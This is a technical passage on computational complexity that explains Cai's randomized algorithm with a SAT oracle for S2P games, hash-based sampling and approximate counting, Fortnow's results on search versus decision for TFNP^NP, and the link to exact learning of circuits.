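The run could have ended sooner, since any sample that contains 7 gets the answer "no". In the first round, three draws from all eight opponents include 7 with probability 1 − (7/8)³, or about 33%. In the second round, two draws from the three surviving opponents include it with probability 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. In the third round, 7 is the only opponent left to draw.

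With the threshold back in place and 000 as the starting witness, the algorithm decides both games without sampling. That witness is a, so the algorithm lists opponents 5, 7 and 8 and checks, for each one, whether any witness beats it. In the original game b beats all three, so the algorithm outputs "yes". In the changed game it finds that no witness beats 7, which is therefore the irrefutable opponent, and it outputs "no".

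## Sampling the surviving opponents with hash functions

In each round, the main loop needs a random sample from the set E of survivors, the opponents that beat every witness on the list. The algorithm can quickly check whether a given string z belongs to E, but E may be a tiny fraction of all 2^n strings. If n = 1,024 and 2^500 opponents survive, a uniformly random string is a survivor with probability 2^−524, so drawing random strings and keeping the survivors would almost certainly produce none.

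The oracle makes it easy to find a survivor, but not a random one. The usual search fixes one bit at a time and always returns the survivor that comes first in dictionary order. Tossing a coin for the next bit whenever there are survivors on both sides makes the search random, but the result can be far from uniform. Suppose that n = 100 and that E contains all 2^50 strings that begin with fifty ones, together with the 50 strings made of fewer than fifty ones followed only by zeros. Choosing 0 at any of the first fifty bits leads to one of those 50 strings, so the search almost always returns one of them, even though E has more than 10^15 members. It returns any other survivor only if all fifty tosses come up 1, which has probability 2^−50.

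The coins would give a uniform sample if the algorithm weighted them by the number of survivors on each side, so sampling leads to counting. Counting the survivors exactly is too hard, because the problem is complete for #P, the class of problems that ask for the number of certificates. Estimating their number from random strings doesn't work either, because the error is a fraction of 2^n, not of |E|. Jeřábek (2008) points out in *Approximate counting by hashing in bounded arithmetic* that such an estimate cannot tell a sparse set from the empty set. In *Pseudorandomness for Approximate Counting and Sampling*, Shaltiel and Umans (2006) call an error measured against 2^n additive and one measured against |E| relative. An estimate with small relative error is NP-hard to compute, since it would distinguish a formula with one satisfying assignment from a formula with none. The sampler therefore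 needs the oracle even to estimate |E|.

### The sampling lemma

Cai's lemma applies to any set whose members a fast algorithm can recognise. It gives a randomized polynomial-time procedure with a SAT oracle that outputs a sample E' of polynomially many members of E, with the guarantee that the main loop relies on. For every subset T of E with more than |E|/2 members,

Pr[E' contains no member of T] ≤ 2^(−2n).

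The probability is over the procedure's coin tosses. T is fixed before the tosses and is not given to the procedure. In the main loop, T is the set of survivors that beat some bad witness.

The lemma guarantees only that, for any set containing more than half of the survivors, the sample is likely to include at least one member of that set. The sampling need not be uniform, so some survivors may appear far more often than others.

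If E has at most n² members, the procedure returns all of them. Otherwise, it first estimates |E| and then uses the estimate to choose hash functions that spread E thinly enough for random draws to work.

### Hash functions from two random numbers

A hash function h maps strings of length n to strings of some length ℓ. A family of hash functions is 2-universal if, for any two different strings z and z' and any two targets α and β, a random member h of the family satisfies

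Pr[h(z) = α and h(z') = β] = 2^(−2ℓ).

Any two strings thus get independent, uniformly random values. The strings collide, meaning h(z) = h(z'), with probability 2^(−ℓ), because they could share any of 2^ℓ values, each with probability 2^(−2ℓ). Jeřábek credits these families to Carter and Wegman.

A completely random function would have this property too, but writing it down would take ℓ · 2^n bits. The standard 2-universal family needs only 2n. It uses the finite field with 2^n elements, in which n-bit strings can be added, multiplied and divided much as fractions can. Draw two field elements a and b at random, and let h(x) be the first ℓ bits of ax + b, where x is the string to be hashed. To see that this works, take two different strings z and z' and any field elements u and v. The equations az + b = u and az' + b = v have exactly one solution:

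a = (u − v)/(z − z') and b = u − az.

Every pair (u, v) is therefore equally likely, and truncating both values to ℓ bits keeps them uniform and independent. If ℓ is larger than n, as it can be in the second stage, we can do the arithmetic in a field with 2^ℓ elements instead. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank define their hash functions this way in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle* (1998).

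The values are only pairwise independent. Once we know az + b and az' + b in full for two distinct strings z and z', we can solve for a and b, which determine the value of every other string. Pairwise independence is enough for Cai's proof, which only counts colliding pairs.

For n = 2 the field has four elements. Addition is bitwise exclusive-or, 00 and 01 play the roles of zero and one, and the remaining products are 10 · 10 = 11, 10 · 11 = 01 and 11 · 11 = 10. With b = 00 and ℓ = 1, the three nonzero choices of a give these hash values:

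| String | a = 01 | a = 10 | a = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any two rows agree in exactly one of the three columns. They also agree when a = 00, which sends every string to the same value. Two of the four choices of a therefore cause a collision, so the collision probability is 1/2, as the definition requires for ℓ = 1.

### Stage one: estimating the number of survivors

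A hash function that sends all members of E to different values proves that |E| is at most 2^ℓ, the number of possible values. But a random function is unlikely to avoid collisions unless 2^ℓ is roughly the square of |E|, which would make the bound far too high.

Michael Sipser's solution, from 1983, is to use several functions and require less of each. A function h isolates a member z of E if no other member of E collides with z under h. In the table above, let E consist of 00, 01 and 11. No function with one output bit can give three strings different values. But a = 01 isolates 11, a = 10 isolates 01, and a = 11 isolates 00, so together the three functions isolate every member of E.

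Sipser's isolation lemma concerns m random functions with ℓ output bits, where m is at least ℓ:

- if |E| ≤ 2^(ℓ−1), then with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−ℓ+1)) every member of E is isolated by at least one function;
- if |E| > m · 2^ℓ, this never happens.

To prove the first part, fix a member z of E. Fewer than 2^(ℓ−1) other members could collide with z, each with probability 2^(−ℓ), so a single function fails to isolate z with probability below 1/2. The probability that all m functions fail is below 2^(−m). Summing over the at most 2^(ℓ−1) members of E gives the bound. For the second part, the strings that one function isolates all have different values, so one function isolates at most 2^ℓ strings and m functions isolate at most m · 2^ℓ.

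The algorithm uses m = 4n hash functions and checks with a single oracle query whether they isolate all of E. One query is enough because a failure has a short certificate, which consists of a member z that no function isolates and, for each function, another member that collides with z under it. The certificate contains 4n + 1 strings, and the hash functions are easy to compute.

The algorithm draws 4n functions for each ℓ from 2 log n + 1 to n + 1 and takes the smallest ℓ for which the oracle confirms isolation. Call it ℓ0. If isolation fails for every ℓ, the algorithm gives up. The estimate is

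U = 4n · 2^ℓ0.

By the second part of the lemma, |E| ≤ U. This holds with certainty, however the coins fall. The lower bound holds with high probability. Let e be the whole number for which 2^(e−1) < |E| ≤ 2^e. For ℓ = e + 1, the first part of the lemma applies, and isolation fails with probability at most 2^(−(4n−e)), which is at most 2^(−3n). If it does not fail, ℓ0 is at most e + 1, and so 2^ℓ0 ≤ 4 · 2^(e−1) < 4|E|. Altogether,

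U/(16n) < |E| ≤ U.

In the earlier example, with n = 1,024 and |E| = 2^500, isolation almost certainly holds at ℓ = 501. It is impossible below ℓ = 488, because 4,096 · 2^487 = 2^499 is less than |E|. So ℓ0 is between 488 and 501, and U is between 2^500 and 2^513. The estimate may be as much as 8,192 times too high, which is still close for a set that makes up only 2^−524 of all strings.

A factor of 16n is good enough for the second stage, but Jeřábek describes how to reduce it. His method estimates the number of lists of c members of E, which is |E|^c. Each list is a string of nc bits, so this estimate is off by a factor of at most 16nc, and its c-th root estimates |E| to within a factor of (16nc)^(1/c). For n = 1,024 and c = 100, this factor is about 1.15. However, the method makes the formulas in the queries much longer.

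Trying every ℓ takes up to 1,005 queries when n = 1,024. A binary search would take about ten, since isolation is very likely at every ℓ above e. *Approximate Model Counting* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) attributes to Larry Stockmeyer the result that, for a fixed accuracy, a number of queries proportional to log n is necessary and sufficient. That many are necessary because there are about n estimates to choose from, one for each order of magnitude, and a yes/no answer can at best halve the number that remain.

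Programs that count the satisfying assignments of large formulas also use hashing, with a SAT solver in place of the oracle. According to *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026), current approximate counters impose parity conditions. Each condition requires the sum of some randomly chosen bits to be even or odd, which fixes one bit of a hash value. These programs then count the assignments that meet all the conditions and scale up the result. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the program ApproxMC routinely handles hundreds of thousands of variables this way.

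### Stage two: drawing survivors through random targets

The algorithm hashes E into a range somewhat larger than E. It picks a random target α in the range and asks the oracle whether some survivor z has h(z) = α. If such a z exists, the algorithm finds it bit by bit; otherwise, it tries another target.

This makes the search feasible. A random n-bit string may have only a tiny chance of being a survivor, but a random target has a reasonable chance of being a survivor's hash value, because the algorithm uses U to set the size of the range. If the range is too small, many survivors share a hash value, and the search always returns the same one of them. If it is too large, most targets are not the hash value of any survivor.

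Cai uses ℓ0 + 2 log n + 1 output bits. The range then has 2n² · 2^ℓ0 values, which equals nU/2. There are fewer than |E|²/2 pairs of survivors, and each pair collides with probability 2/(nU). The expected number of colliding pairs is therefore less than

(|E|²/2) · 2/(nU) = |E|²/(nU) ≤ |E|/n,

where the last step uses |E| ≤ U. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches t times its average with probability at most 1/t. So the number of colliding pairs is |E|/8 or more with probability at most 8/n.

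A hash function is good if it has at most |E|/8 colliding pairs. Each pair involves two survivors, so at most |E|/4 survivors collide with another. The other survivors, at least 3|E|/4 in total, each have a hash value that no other survivor shares, which Cai calls a unique image. Since T contains more than half of E, at least |E|/4 members of T have unique images.

Suppose a target hits, meaning that it is the value of at least one survivor. Every value that E takes is then equally likely to be the target, and E takes at most |E| different values. At least |E|/4 of these are unique images of members of T, so the survivor that the search returns belongs to T with probability at least 1/4. The search's preference for the first string in dictionary order doesn't affect this bound, because no other survivor shares a unique image.

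For example, suppose there are eight survivors, of which six have unique images and two collide. There is one colliding pair, which is exactly |E|/8, so the function is good. The survivors take seven values, so a hit returns each of the six, and the first of the colliding two, with probability 1/7. It never returns the other, so the sample is not uniform. But any five survivors include at least three of the six with unique images, so a hit returns one of the five with probability at least 3/7.

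How many targets does it take to get a hit? Under a good function, E takes at least 3|E|/4 values, and the range has nU/2 < 8n²|E| values, because U < 16n|E|. A target hits with probability at least 3/(32n²). The algorithm tries up to 20n³ targets, and with a good function they all miss with probability at most

(1 − 3/(32n²))^(20n³) < e^(−15n/8).

In the example with n = 1,024 and 2^500 survivors, the range has between 2^509 and 2^522 values, depending on ℓ0. A target hits about once in 512 tries at best and about once in four million at worst. The limit of 20n³ tries is polynomial in n, but here it is more than 21 billion, which is impractical.

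A single hash function may not be good, and the algorithm cannot directly check whether it is. So it draws n functions independently and tries to get one survivor through each. The probability that none of the n functions is good is at most (8/n)^n. The algorithm repeats the whole procedure 5n times, which produces at most 5n² survivors. If a repetition has a hit under a good function, it includes a member of T with probability at least 1/4, so the probability that 5n such repetitions all fail is at most (3/4)^(5n).

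### Adding up the failures

Four things can go wrong: the estimate, the choice of hash functions, the search for a hit, and the draws themselves. The probability that the sample misses T is at most the sum

2^(−3n) + 5n · [(8/n)^n + e^(−15n/8)] + (3/4)^(5n),

and Cai needs this to be below 2^(−2n). The table gives the size of each term, with exponents rounded to whole numbers.

| What goes wrong | Bound | n = 64 | n = 1,024 |
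|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation fails at ℓ = e + 1 | 2^(−3n) | 2^−192 | 2^−3072 |
| Some repetition has no good function | 5n · (8/n)^n | 2^−184 | 2^−7156 |
| Some good function gets no hit | 5n · e^(−15n/8) | 2^−165 | 2^−2758 |
| All repetitions miss T | (3/4)^(5n) | 2^−133 | 2^−2125 |
| Required total | 2^(−2n) | 2^−128 | 2^−2048 |

The last source of failure dominates. Using 5n repetitions is only just enough, since (3/4)^5 is about 0.237 and must be below 1/4 for the bound to hold. With 4n repetitions the term would be (0.316)^n, which is too large for every n.

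The inequality holds for n ≥ 38. Cai takes n to be a power of 2, so the smallest usable value is 64. At n = 32, the term (8/n)^n equals 2^(−2n), so multiplying it by 5n makes the bound 160 times too large. We can pad shorter strings to length 64 with bits that the judge ignores, so requiring n ≥ 64 is not a real restriction.

Every string in the sample is a survivor, regardless of the coin flips, because the query that finds it requires it to be one. If the sampling fails, the result is at worst a poor sample or no sample, and neither can cause a wrong answer.

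### Exactly uniform samples, and why the proof does without them

Better samplers already existed when Cai wrote his proof. Survivors are certificates for an NP question, and in 1986 Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani reduced the problem of drawing such a certificate uniformly at random to approximate counting. The lecture notes *Approx. Counting ⇐⇒ Approx. Sampling* also credit them with proving that an efficient method for either approximate counting or approximately uniform sampling gives an efficient method for the other.

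Bellare and colleagues recount that Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani could sample certificates exactly uniformly with a Σ2 oracle, but only almost uniformly, with an exponentially small error, using an NP oracle. Edmonds remarks in a master's thesis that this difference in oracles might have been taken as circumstantial evidence that exactly uniform sampling is harder than almost uniform sampling. Bellare and colleagues removed this evidence by showing that an NP oracle is enough for exactly uniform sampling.

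Their method also hashes E, but into a range smaller than E, so many survivors share each value and form a cell. For n = 1,024 and |E| = 2^500, the algorithm hashes to 480 bits, so a cell has n² = 2^20 members on average. The oracle confirms that every cell has fewer than 2n² = 2^21 members. The algorithm then picks a random cell, lists its members, and draws a random number j between 1 and 2^21. If the cell has a j-th member, the algorithm outputs it. Otherwise it reports failure.

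The deliberate failures make the output uniform by keeping members of small cells from coming up too often. The method outputs any given survivor with probability 2^−480 · 2^−21 = 2^−501, whatever the size of its cell. There are 2^500 survivors, so the method succeeds half of the time in this example. In general it succeeds with probability at least 0.2, and repeating it makes failure as unlikely as we like.

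An exactly uniform sampler that runs in bounded time on fair coins must sometimes fail. To choose among three survivors without ever failing, it would have to pick each with probability 1/3. But after t coin tosses, the probability of every outcome is a multiple of 2^(−t), and 1/3 is not such a multiple.

Bellare and colleagues need stronger hash functions than ax + b because all 2^480 cells must have a reasonable size at once. To prove this with a union bound, they need the probability that any given cell has an unreasonable size to be very small, and pairwise independence does not guarantee that. They therefore use polynomials with n random coefficients instead of two, which make the hash values of any n strings independent.

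*Yet Another Proof that BPP ⊆ PH* (Volkovich, 2026) adapts the idea of cells to prove that BPP and MA are in ZPP^NP. For a BPP question, either at least three quarters of all coin sequences lead to "yes" or at least three quarters lead to "no". A set that large has a crowded cell under every hash function, while a set with at most a quarter of all sequences rarely has one. The machine asks the oracle whether the "yes" sequences have a crowded cell and whether the "no" sequences do. If only one set has one, the machine gives that set's answer, and if both do, it outputs "don't know". Comparing the sizes of two sets wouldn't settle an S2P question, because a "yes" input may have only one irrefutable witness.

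The main loop uses only the fact that a witness which loses to most survivors will lose to some member of the sample, so the probability of drawing any particular survivor doesn't matter. Cai could also have used a uniform sampler, which would have allowed a smaller sample. For n = 1,024, a sample of 2,048 exactly uniform draws would have been enough, while his procedure may return more than five million survivors.

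Shaltiel and Umans similarly treat Cai's proof as a reduction from deciding S2P to sampling. The reduction itself uses no randomness, and it works with any method of producing suitable samples, including a deterministic one. They require every small circuit to accept the same fraction of the sample as of the whole set, to within an error of 1/2. The judge with x and y fixed is such a circuit, so if y loses to no member of the sample, it can lose to at most half of the survivors, and the loop makes the same progress as before.

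They construct such samples deterministically with an NP oracle, assuming that some problem solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle requires exponentially large nondeterministic circuits of the kind that corresponds to NP ∩ coNP. It follows that S2P equals P^NP under this assumption. The result is conditional because nobody has proved circuit lower bounds this strong. With the techniques known in 2006, derandomizing ZPP^NP algorithms in general would have needed a stronger assumption.

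Cai acknowledged that earlier samplers would work, but he proved his own lemma because the proof is short and self-contained, and because it avoids an appearance of circularity in an application to the Karp–Lipton theorem. That theorem states that the polynomial hierarchy collapses if SAT has polynomial-size circuits. The strongest earlier version of it gave a collapse to ZPP^NP, and its proofs relied on the work of Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani. Samik Sengupta had noticed that a much simpler argument gives a collapse to S2P, which Cai's theorem shows is at least as strong. If Cai had taken his sampler from the earlier proofs, showing that Sengupta's collapse is at least as strong would have depended on them. He added that this makes no logical difference, since any proof of the lemma is acceptable.

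## Knowing who wins without holding the winning witness

Cai's algorithm determines which prover has an irrefutable string, but it can finish without finding one, as it did in the run with eight opponents. No known algorithm that uses random coins and a SAT oracle, as Cai's does, always finds an irrefutable string, and there is evidence that no such algorithm exists.

### Search problems that always have a solution

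*Search versus Decision* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, compares a decision problem to asking whether a haystack contains a needle, and a search problem to finding the needle. Decision is never harder than search, because anyone who has found a solution knows that one exists. For SAT the two are about equally hard, because SAT is self-reducible.

For other problems the gap can be large. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the decision problem has the same answer for every input, but nobody knows how to find a factor in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. In lecture slides on such problems, Robere calls their decision versions "boring".

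Factoring belongs to the class TFNP. A search problem is in TFNP if every input has a solution of polynomial length and a polynomial-time algorithm can check any proposed solution. TFNP^NP is the larger class in which the checking algorithm may also consult a SAT oracle.

One problem in TFNP^NP is range avoidance. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (Ren and Williams, 2026) describes it as the search problem behind counting arguments. Given a circuit C that maps n bits to n + 1 bits, the task is to find a string of n + 1 bits that C never outputs. There are 2^(n+1) strings of that length and C outputs at most 2^n of them, so at least half are solutions. We can check a candidate s with a single query to the NP oracle, which determines whether C(u) = s for some u.

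The search problem for S2P is also in TFNP^NP. For a judge V that defines a language in S2P, the problem is to find, given x, an irrefutable string for either side. The definition of S2P guarantees that one exists, and one NP query checks a candidate. Fortnow proved that, conversely, every problem in TFNP^NP reduces to finding irrefutable strings in some S2P game, so the search problem for S2P is equivalent to TFNP^NP.

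The reduction is what *Downward self-reducibility in the total function polynomial hierarchy* (2025) calls many-to-one, meaning that one fast function translates the input and another translates the solution back. The equivalence is between two classes of problems and doesn't identify one hardest game. According to *Total Search Problems in ZPP* (2025), researchers believe that even TFNP has no complete problem, meaning one to which all its other problems reduce.

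### Turning a search problem into a game

Take any problem in TFNP^NP, and let M be the algorithm that checks a proposed solution s for an input x with the help of a SAT oracle. In Fortnow's game, the prover for "yes" submits a witness y with three parts:

- a proposed solution s;
- the oracle's answer to each query that M makes while checking s;
- a satisfying assignment for every formula whose answer is "satisfiable".

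The prover for "no" challenges a single "unsatisfiable" answer. Its string z consists of the number of a query and an assignment for that query's formula.

The judge has no oracle, so it runs M on x and s with the answers from y. z wins if any assignment in y does not satisfy its formula, if M rejects s, or if z points to a formula marked "unsatisfiable" and supplies an assignment that satisfies it. Otherwise y wins, and all of these checks take polynomial time.

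If s is a solution and y contains the oracle's true answers, y is irrefutable, because M accepts s, the assignments pass their checks, and no z can satisfy an unsatisfiable formula.

Conversely, every irrefutable y contains a solution. Its "satisfiable" answers are correct because the judge has tested an assignment for each. Its "unsatisfiable" answers are correct because an assignment that satisfied one of those formulas would give a winning z. M's later queries can depend on earlier answers, but since all the answers are correct, the judge has run M exactly as it would run with the real oracle. M accepts in that run, so s is a solution. An algorithm that finds an irrefutable y can therefore output s, which is the first part of y.

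A dishonest prover who changes "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable" would need a satisfying assignment that doesn't exist, so the judge can catch the change without help. If the prover instead changes "satisfiable" to "unsatisfiable", the judge has nothing to test and needs the other prover's string. The proof that S2P contains P^NP handles these two cases similarly, except that both provers submit full records.

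The reduction puts the oracle's answers into the witness, which also replaces a check that makes many queries with a single "for all z" test. *Unprovability of Strong Complexity Lower Bounds in Bounded Arithmetic* (2023) defines the class TFΣ2 by requiring a test of this form, so TFΣ2 and TFNP^NP are equally hard up to reductions.

Every input of a TFNP^NP problem has a solution, so the prover for "yes" has an irrefutable witness in every instance of Fortnow's game, and the language the game defines is the set of all strings. An algorithm can decide this language by printing "yes" without reading the input, but finding an irrefutable witness is as hard as the original search problem, which can be any problem in TFNP^NP.

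The difficulty of the search thus depends on the judge as well as the language. A judge who always rules for "yes" defines the same language, but with that judge every witness is irrefutable.

Range avoidance gives an especially simple game, because M makes only one query and accepts only if the answer is "unsatisfiable". We can leave out the record, so the witness is a string s, the opponent is an input u, and u wins exactly when C(u) = s. For example, let C map two bits u1 and u2 to the three bits (u1, u2, u1 ∧ u2). Its outputs are 000, 010, 100 and 111. Each of these loses to one opponent, and the other four strings, 001, 011, 101 and 110, are irrefutable.

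In this game the two witnesses 000 and 010 are collectively irrefutable. The only opponent that beats 000 is u = 00, and it loses to 010. Any two different strings are collectively irrefutable for any circuit, since C(u) cannot equal both. A collectively irrefutable set is therefore very easy to find here, but it may not contain any string that solves the problem.

A randomized machine with a SAT oracle can solve range avoidance easily, because a random string is a solution with probability at least 1/2 and the machine can check it with one query. But TFNP^NP also contains problems whose solutions may be extremely rare, and the next argument uses one of them.

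### If search reduced to decision

Search reduces to decision for S2P if, for every judge V that defines a language in S2P, a polynomial-time algorithm can find irrefutable strings by asking yes/no questions about some language in S2P. Fortnow's corollary is that if this holds, then ZPP^NP contains all of Σ2 ∩ Π2.

To derive it, take a language L in Σ2 ∩ Π2. Membership and non-membership in L are both exists-forall statements, so there are polynomial-time checks A and B such that

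x ∈ L if and only if ∃u ∀v A(x, u, v) = 1

x ∉ L if and only if ∃u ∀v B(x, u, v) = 1

Given x, the problem is to find a pair (b, u) in which either b = 1 and u passes check A for every v, or b = 0 and u passes check B for every v. Exactly one of these cases is possible for each x, so a solution always exists and every solution has the same bit b. One NP query checks a proposed pair. The problem is therefore in TFNP^NP, and solving it decides L, since b shows whether x is in L.

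By Fortnow's theorem, this problem reduces to finding an irrefutable string in an S2P game. By assumption, that reduces to answering yes/no questions about an S2P language, which Cai's algorithm can do. The algorithm never gives a wrong answer, but it can return "don't know". A few repetitions make that so unlikely that all of the polynomially many questions almost certainly get an answer. The whole procedure is therefore a ZPP^NP algorithm for L.

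The game in this argument does not show that L itself is in S2P. Its prover for "yes" supplies u whether or not x is in L, and the other prover only looks for a v that refutes u. In a game for L, one prover would submit a u for check A and the other a u' for check B, and the judge could not compare them.

The assumption has an even stronger consequence, that S2P equals Σ2 ∩ Π2. Russell and Sundaram's argument about records also works when the oracle is an S2P language, so S2P contains every language that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide with such an oracle. If search reduced to decision, L would be one of these languages. Russell and Sundaram suspected, however, that S2P is strictly smaller than Σ2 ∩ Π2.

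Fortnow credits these results to himself but had the language model Gemini 3 Pro generate most of the paper's text. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) reproduces some of his prompts, including the request to add the corollary.

### How unlikely is the consequence?

Randomness probably adds little to an algorithm with a SAT oracle, which is one reason to doubt that ZPP^NP contains Σ2 ∩ Π2. The class BPP^NP is like ZPP^NP but allows a small probability of error. Chakaravarthy and Roy, in *Arthur and Merlin as Oracles*, cite a theorem of Klivans and van Melkebeek that BPP^NP equals P^NP if some problem in a certain exponential-time class requires exponentially large circuits, even when the circuits can query a SAT oracle. ZPP^NP would then equal P^NP too, because it lies between P^NP and BPP^NP.

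Under this hypothesis, the containment would make Σ2 ∩ Π2 equal to P^NP. The corresponding statement one level lower in the hierarchy is that NP ∩ coNP equals P, which most complexity theorists reject, partly because it would give a fast algorithm for factoring.

Relative to an oracle of Buhrman and Fortnow, ZPP^NP does not contain Σ2 ∩ Π2. The steps in the corollary hold relative to every oracle, so relative to this one, search does not reduce to decision for S2P.

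None of this rules out the containment, which isn't known to collapse the polynomial hierarchy. If P equals NP, the containment holds, because every level of the hierarchy then equals P. Disproving the containment would therefore prove that P differs from NP.

Chakaravarthy and Roy had earlier obtained a stronger consequence from a stronger assumption, proving that the polynomial hierarchy collapses to BPP^NP if a ZPP^NP algorithm solves the problem FindIC. The input to FindIC is a circuit that computes the entries of a matrix promised to have an all-ones row or an all-zeros column, and the task is to find such a row or column.

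Given an arbitrary Σ2 question, "is there a y such that D(x, y, z) = 1 for every z?", the machine runs the supposed algorithm on the matrix of D. If the answer is yes, the matrix has an all-ones row, so the promise holds and the algorithm finds such a row with high probability. If the answer is no, the matrix may violate the promise and the algorithm may output anything. The machine uses one query to check whether the output is an all-ones row, so it never accepts wrongly. BPP^NP therefore contains Σ2, and the collapse follows from known results.

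This argument doesn't work for Fortnow's search problem, which fixes the judge in advance and requires the matrix to have an irrefutable string for every input x. D meets that condition only for some inputs. An algorithm for one such judge need not solve FindIC. Fortnow's corollary therefore covers only Σ2 ∩ Π2, where the two checks A and B can be combined into a game that always has an irrefutable string.

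*Exponential-Size Circuit Complexity is Comeager in Symmetric Exponential Time* (2026) describes single-valued FS2P algorithms, which use two provers to compute a string. The judge outputs a string instead of a verdict, and each prover has a submission that forces one particular output, whatever the other prover submits. Each bit of this output is the answer to an S2P question, so Cai's algorithm can compute the whole string bit by bit. The obstacle to computing an irrefutable witness this way is that a game may have many such witnesses, and the judge need not favour any of them.

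### One string or many

Suppose Cai's algorithm has established that x is a "yes" input, and let n = 100. The table lists what else a ZPP^NP machine can find with high probability.

| Object | Witnesses in it | ZPP^NP algorithm known? |
|---|---|---|
| A witness that beats at least 99% of the opponents | 1 | yes |
| A set in which at least one member beats any given opponent | at most 101 | yes |
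| A set in which more than half of the members beat any given opponent | 606 | yes |
| A set in which more than 99% of the members beat any given opponent | 40,198 | yes |
| A witness that beats every opponent | 1 | no |

On a "no" input, the same holds with the two sides exchanged. One round of sampling produces the single strong witness, and the main loop produces the set of 101 if we let it run until no opponent survives.

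Chakaravarthy and Roy call the two larger sets *strong* collectively irrefutable sets. They attribute the method to Cai, who used it for the case of one half. The algorithm again adds one witness at a time, but it keeps the opponents that have already lost. It sorts all 2^n opponents into groups by the number of listed witnesses that beat them, samples every group, and asks the oracle for a witness that beats all the samples, which always exists on a "yes" input. With large enough samples, the new witness almost certainly beats at least a fraction p of each group.

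To see why this works, take p = 3/4 and give each opponent a weight of 1. Whenever a new witness beats an opponent, divide that opponent's weight by 3. In each group, at least three quarters of the opponents lose, so the total weight falls to at most

1/4 + (3/4) · (1/3) = 1/2

of what it was. After t rounds the total is at most 2^(100 − t). An opponent that has lost to at most half of the t witnesses still has a weight of at least 3^(−t/2), or about 0.577^t. For t = 482 this is more than the total weight, so no such opponent exists.

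Chakaravarthy and Roy's general bound is a little less economical. For every opponent to lose to more than a fraction α of the set, they take p = (1 + α)/2 and

t ≥ 2(n + 1)(1 + α)/(1 − α),

which gives 606 for α = 1/2 and 40,198 for α = 99%. The bound grows without limit as α approaches 1, so this method doesn't lead to an irrefutable witness either.

A strong set does nearly as well as an irrefutable witness when the provers submit their strings without seeing each other's. A prover who picks a random member of the largest set in the table wins with probability above 99% against any fixed opposing string. An opponent who saw the chosen string before replying might still beat it.

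Chakaravarthy and Roy point out that any of these sets proves that x is in L as well as an irrefutable witness does. This holds only because of the guarantee in the definition of S2P. Goldreich and Wigderson proved that every 2^n by 2^n matrix has a collectively irrefutable set of at most n rows or at most n columns, and without the guarantee a matrix can have both. Hirsch and Volkovich showed how to find a collectively irrefutable set of at most 6n + 1 strings in any matrix of this size, using an oracle for approximate counting and no randomness.

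One can sometimes merge a collective set into a single string that serves as an irrefutable witness. Chakaravarthy and Roy give an example that assumes SAT has circuits of size n^k for formulas of length n. In their game, the witness is a circuit of that size, and the opponent is a formula together with an assignment. The judge modifies the circuit so that it accepts a formula only after finding a satisfying assignment by self-reducibility. The opponent wins if its assignment satisfies the formula but the modified circuit rejects the formula.

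A correct circuit is irrefutable in this game. Their algorithm finds 2n circuits that are collectively irrefutable, so every satisfiable formula is accepted by at least one of them. None of the modified circuits accepts an unsatisfiable formula. Joining them with "or" therefore produces a single circuit that decides SAT correctly for every formula of length n. Its size is proportional to n^(k+2), which is larger than the game allows a witness to be.

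The merger works because the modified circuits may wrongly reject but never wrongly accept, so a single "yes" is correct even if every other circuit rejects. In the range avoidance game, both strings in the collective set {000, 010} are outputs of the circuit, and there is no comparable way to combine them into a string that the circuit never outputs.

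## Other algorithms that decide the same game

The main loop of Cai's algorithm closely resembles an older algorithm from learning theory. *Oracles and Queries That Are Sufficient for Exact Learning* (Bshouty, Cleve, Gavaldà and colleagues, 1996) showed that a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can identify an unknown circuit from counterexamples to its guesses. Some later algorithms decide S2P games by estimating the value of a zero-sum game, and others use a stronger oracle instead of randomness.

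### Learning a circuit by discarding candidates

In exact learning, a teacher has a function f from n bits to one bit. The learner knows only that some circuit with an s-bit description computes f. The learner proposes a circuit g, and the teacher either confirms that g agrees with f on every input or returns a counterexample, an input on which the two differ.

Littlestone's halving algorithm needs few proposals (Tamon 2014, *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle*). It proposes the majority vote of all candidates, which are the circuits that agree with f on every counterexample so far. If the vote is wrong on some input, at least half of the candidates are also wrong on it and are eliminated. However, a vote among up to 2^s circuits is itself a circuit of exponential size.

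Bshouty and colleagues instead use the majority vote of a random sample of candidates. Checking whether a circuit is a candidate is fast, so the learner can draw candidates with the sampler of Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani and an NP oracle. If more than three quarters of the candidates are right on an input, then by Hoeffding's inequality a vote among m random candidates is wrong there with probability at most e^(−m/8). There are 2^n inputs, so for n = 100 a sample of 610 candidates is enough to make the vote right on all such inputs with probability at least 99.9%. When it is, at least a quarter of the candidates are wrong on any counterexample, and the counterexample rules them out. If s = 1,000 and this holds for every sample, the learner sees fewer than 2,410 counterexamples, because (3/4)^2410 · 2^1000 is less than 1 and the correct circuit always remains a candidate.

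Shaltiel and Umans describe this learner and a version of Cai's loop in almost the same steps. The candidates correspond to the surviving opponents, and a counterexample corresponds to a new witness, which removes some of them. The correct circuit corresponds to an irrefutable opponent, because no counterexample can remove it. The teacher's confirmation corresponds to the answer that no witness beats the sample. In both cases the sample succeeds as a whole, even if no single string in it would succeed alone. The learner's final proposal is therefore larger than the circuit it set out to find. Tamon gives a bound on the proposal's size proportional to sn + n log n, where s is now the size of that circuit.

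Unlike the learner, Cai's algorithm has no teacher and finds the next witness itself with the NP oracle. This witness must beat every opponent in the sample, whereas a teacher's counterexample only has to beat a majority. Cai's algorithm therefore removes half of the survivors per round, while the learner removes a quarter of the candidates. An S2P game may also have no irrefutable opponent, in which case the survivors run out and the answer is "yes". The learner's candidates cannot run out, because a correct circuit is assumed to exist.

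An NP oracle can also replace the teacher for some functions, including SAT. Köbler and Watanabe used the SAT case to strengthen the Karp–Lipton theorem.

### Estimating the value of an exponentially large game

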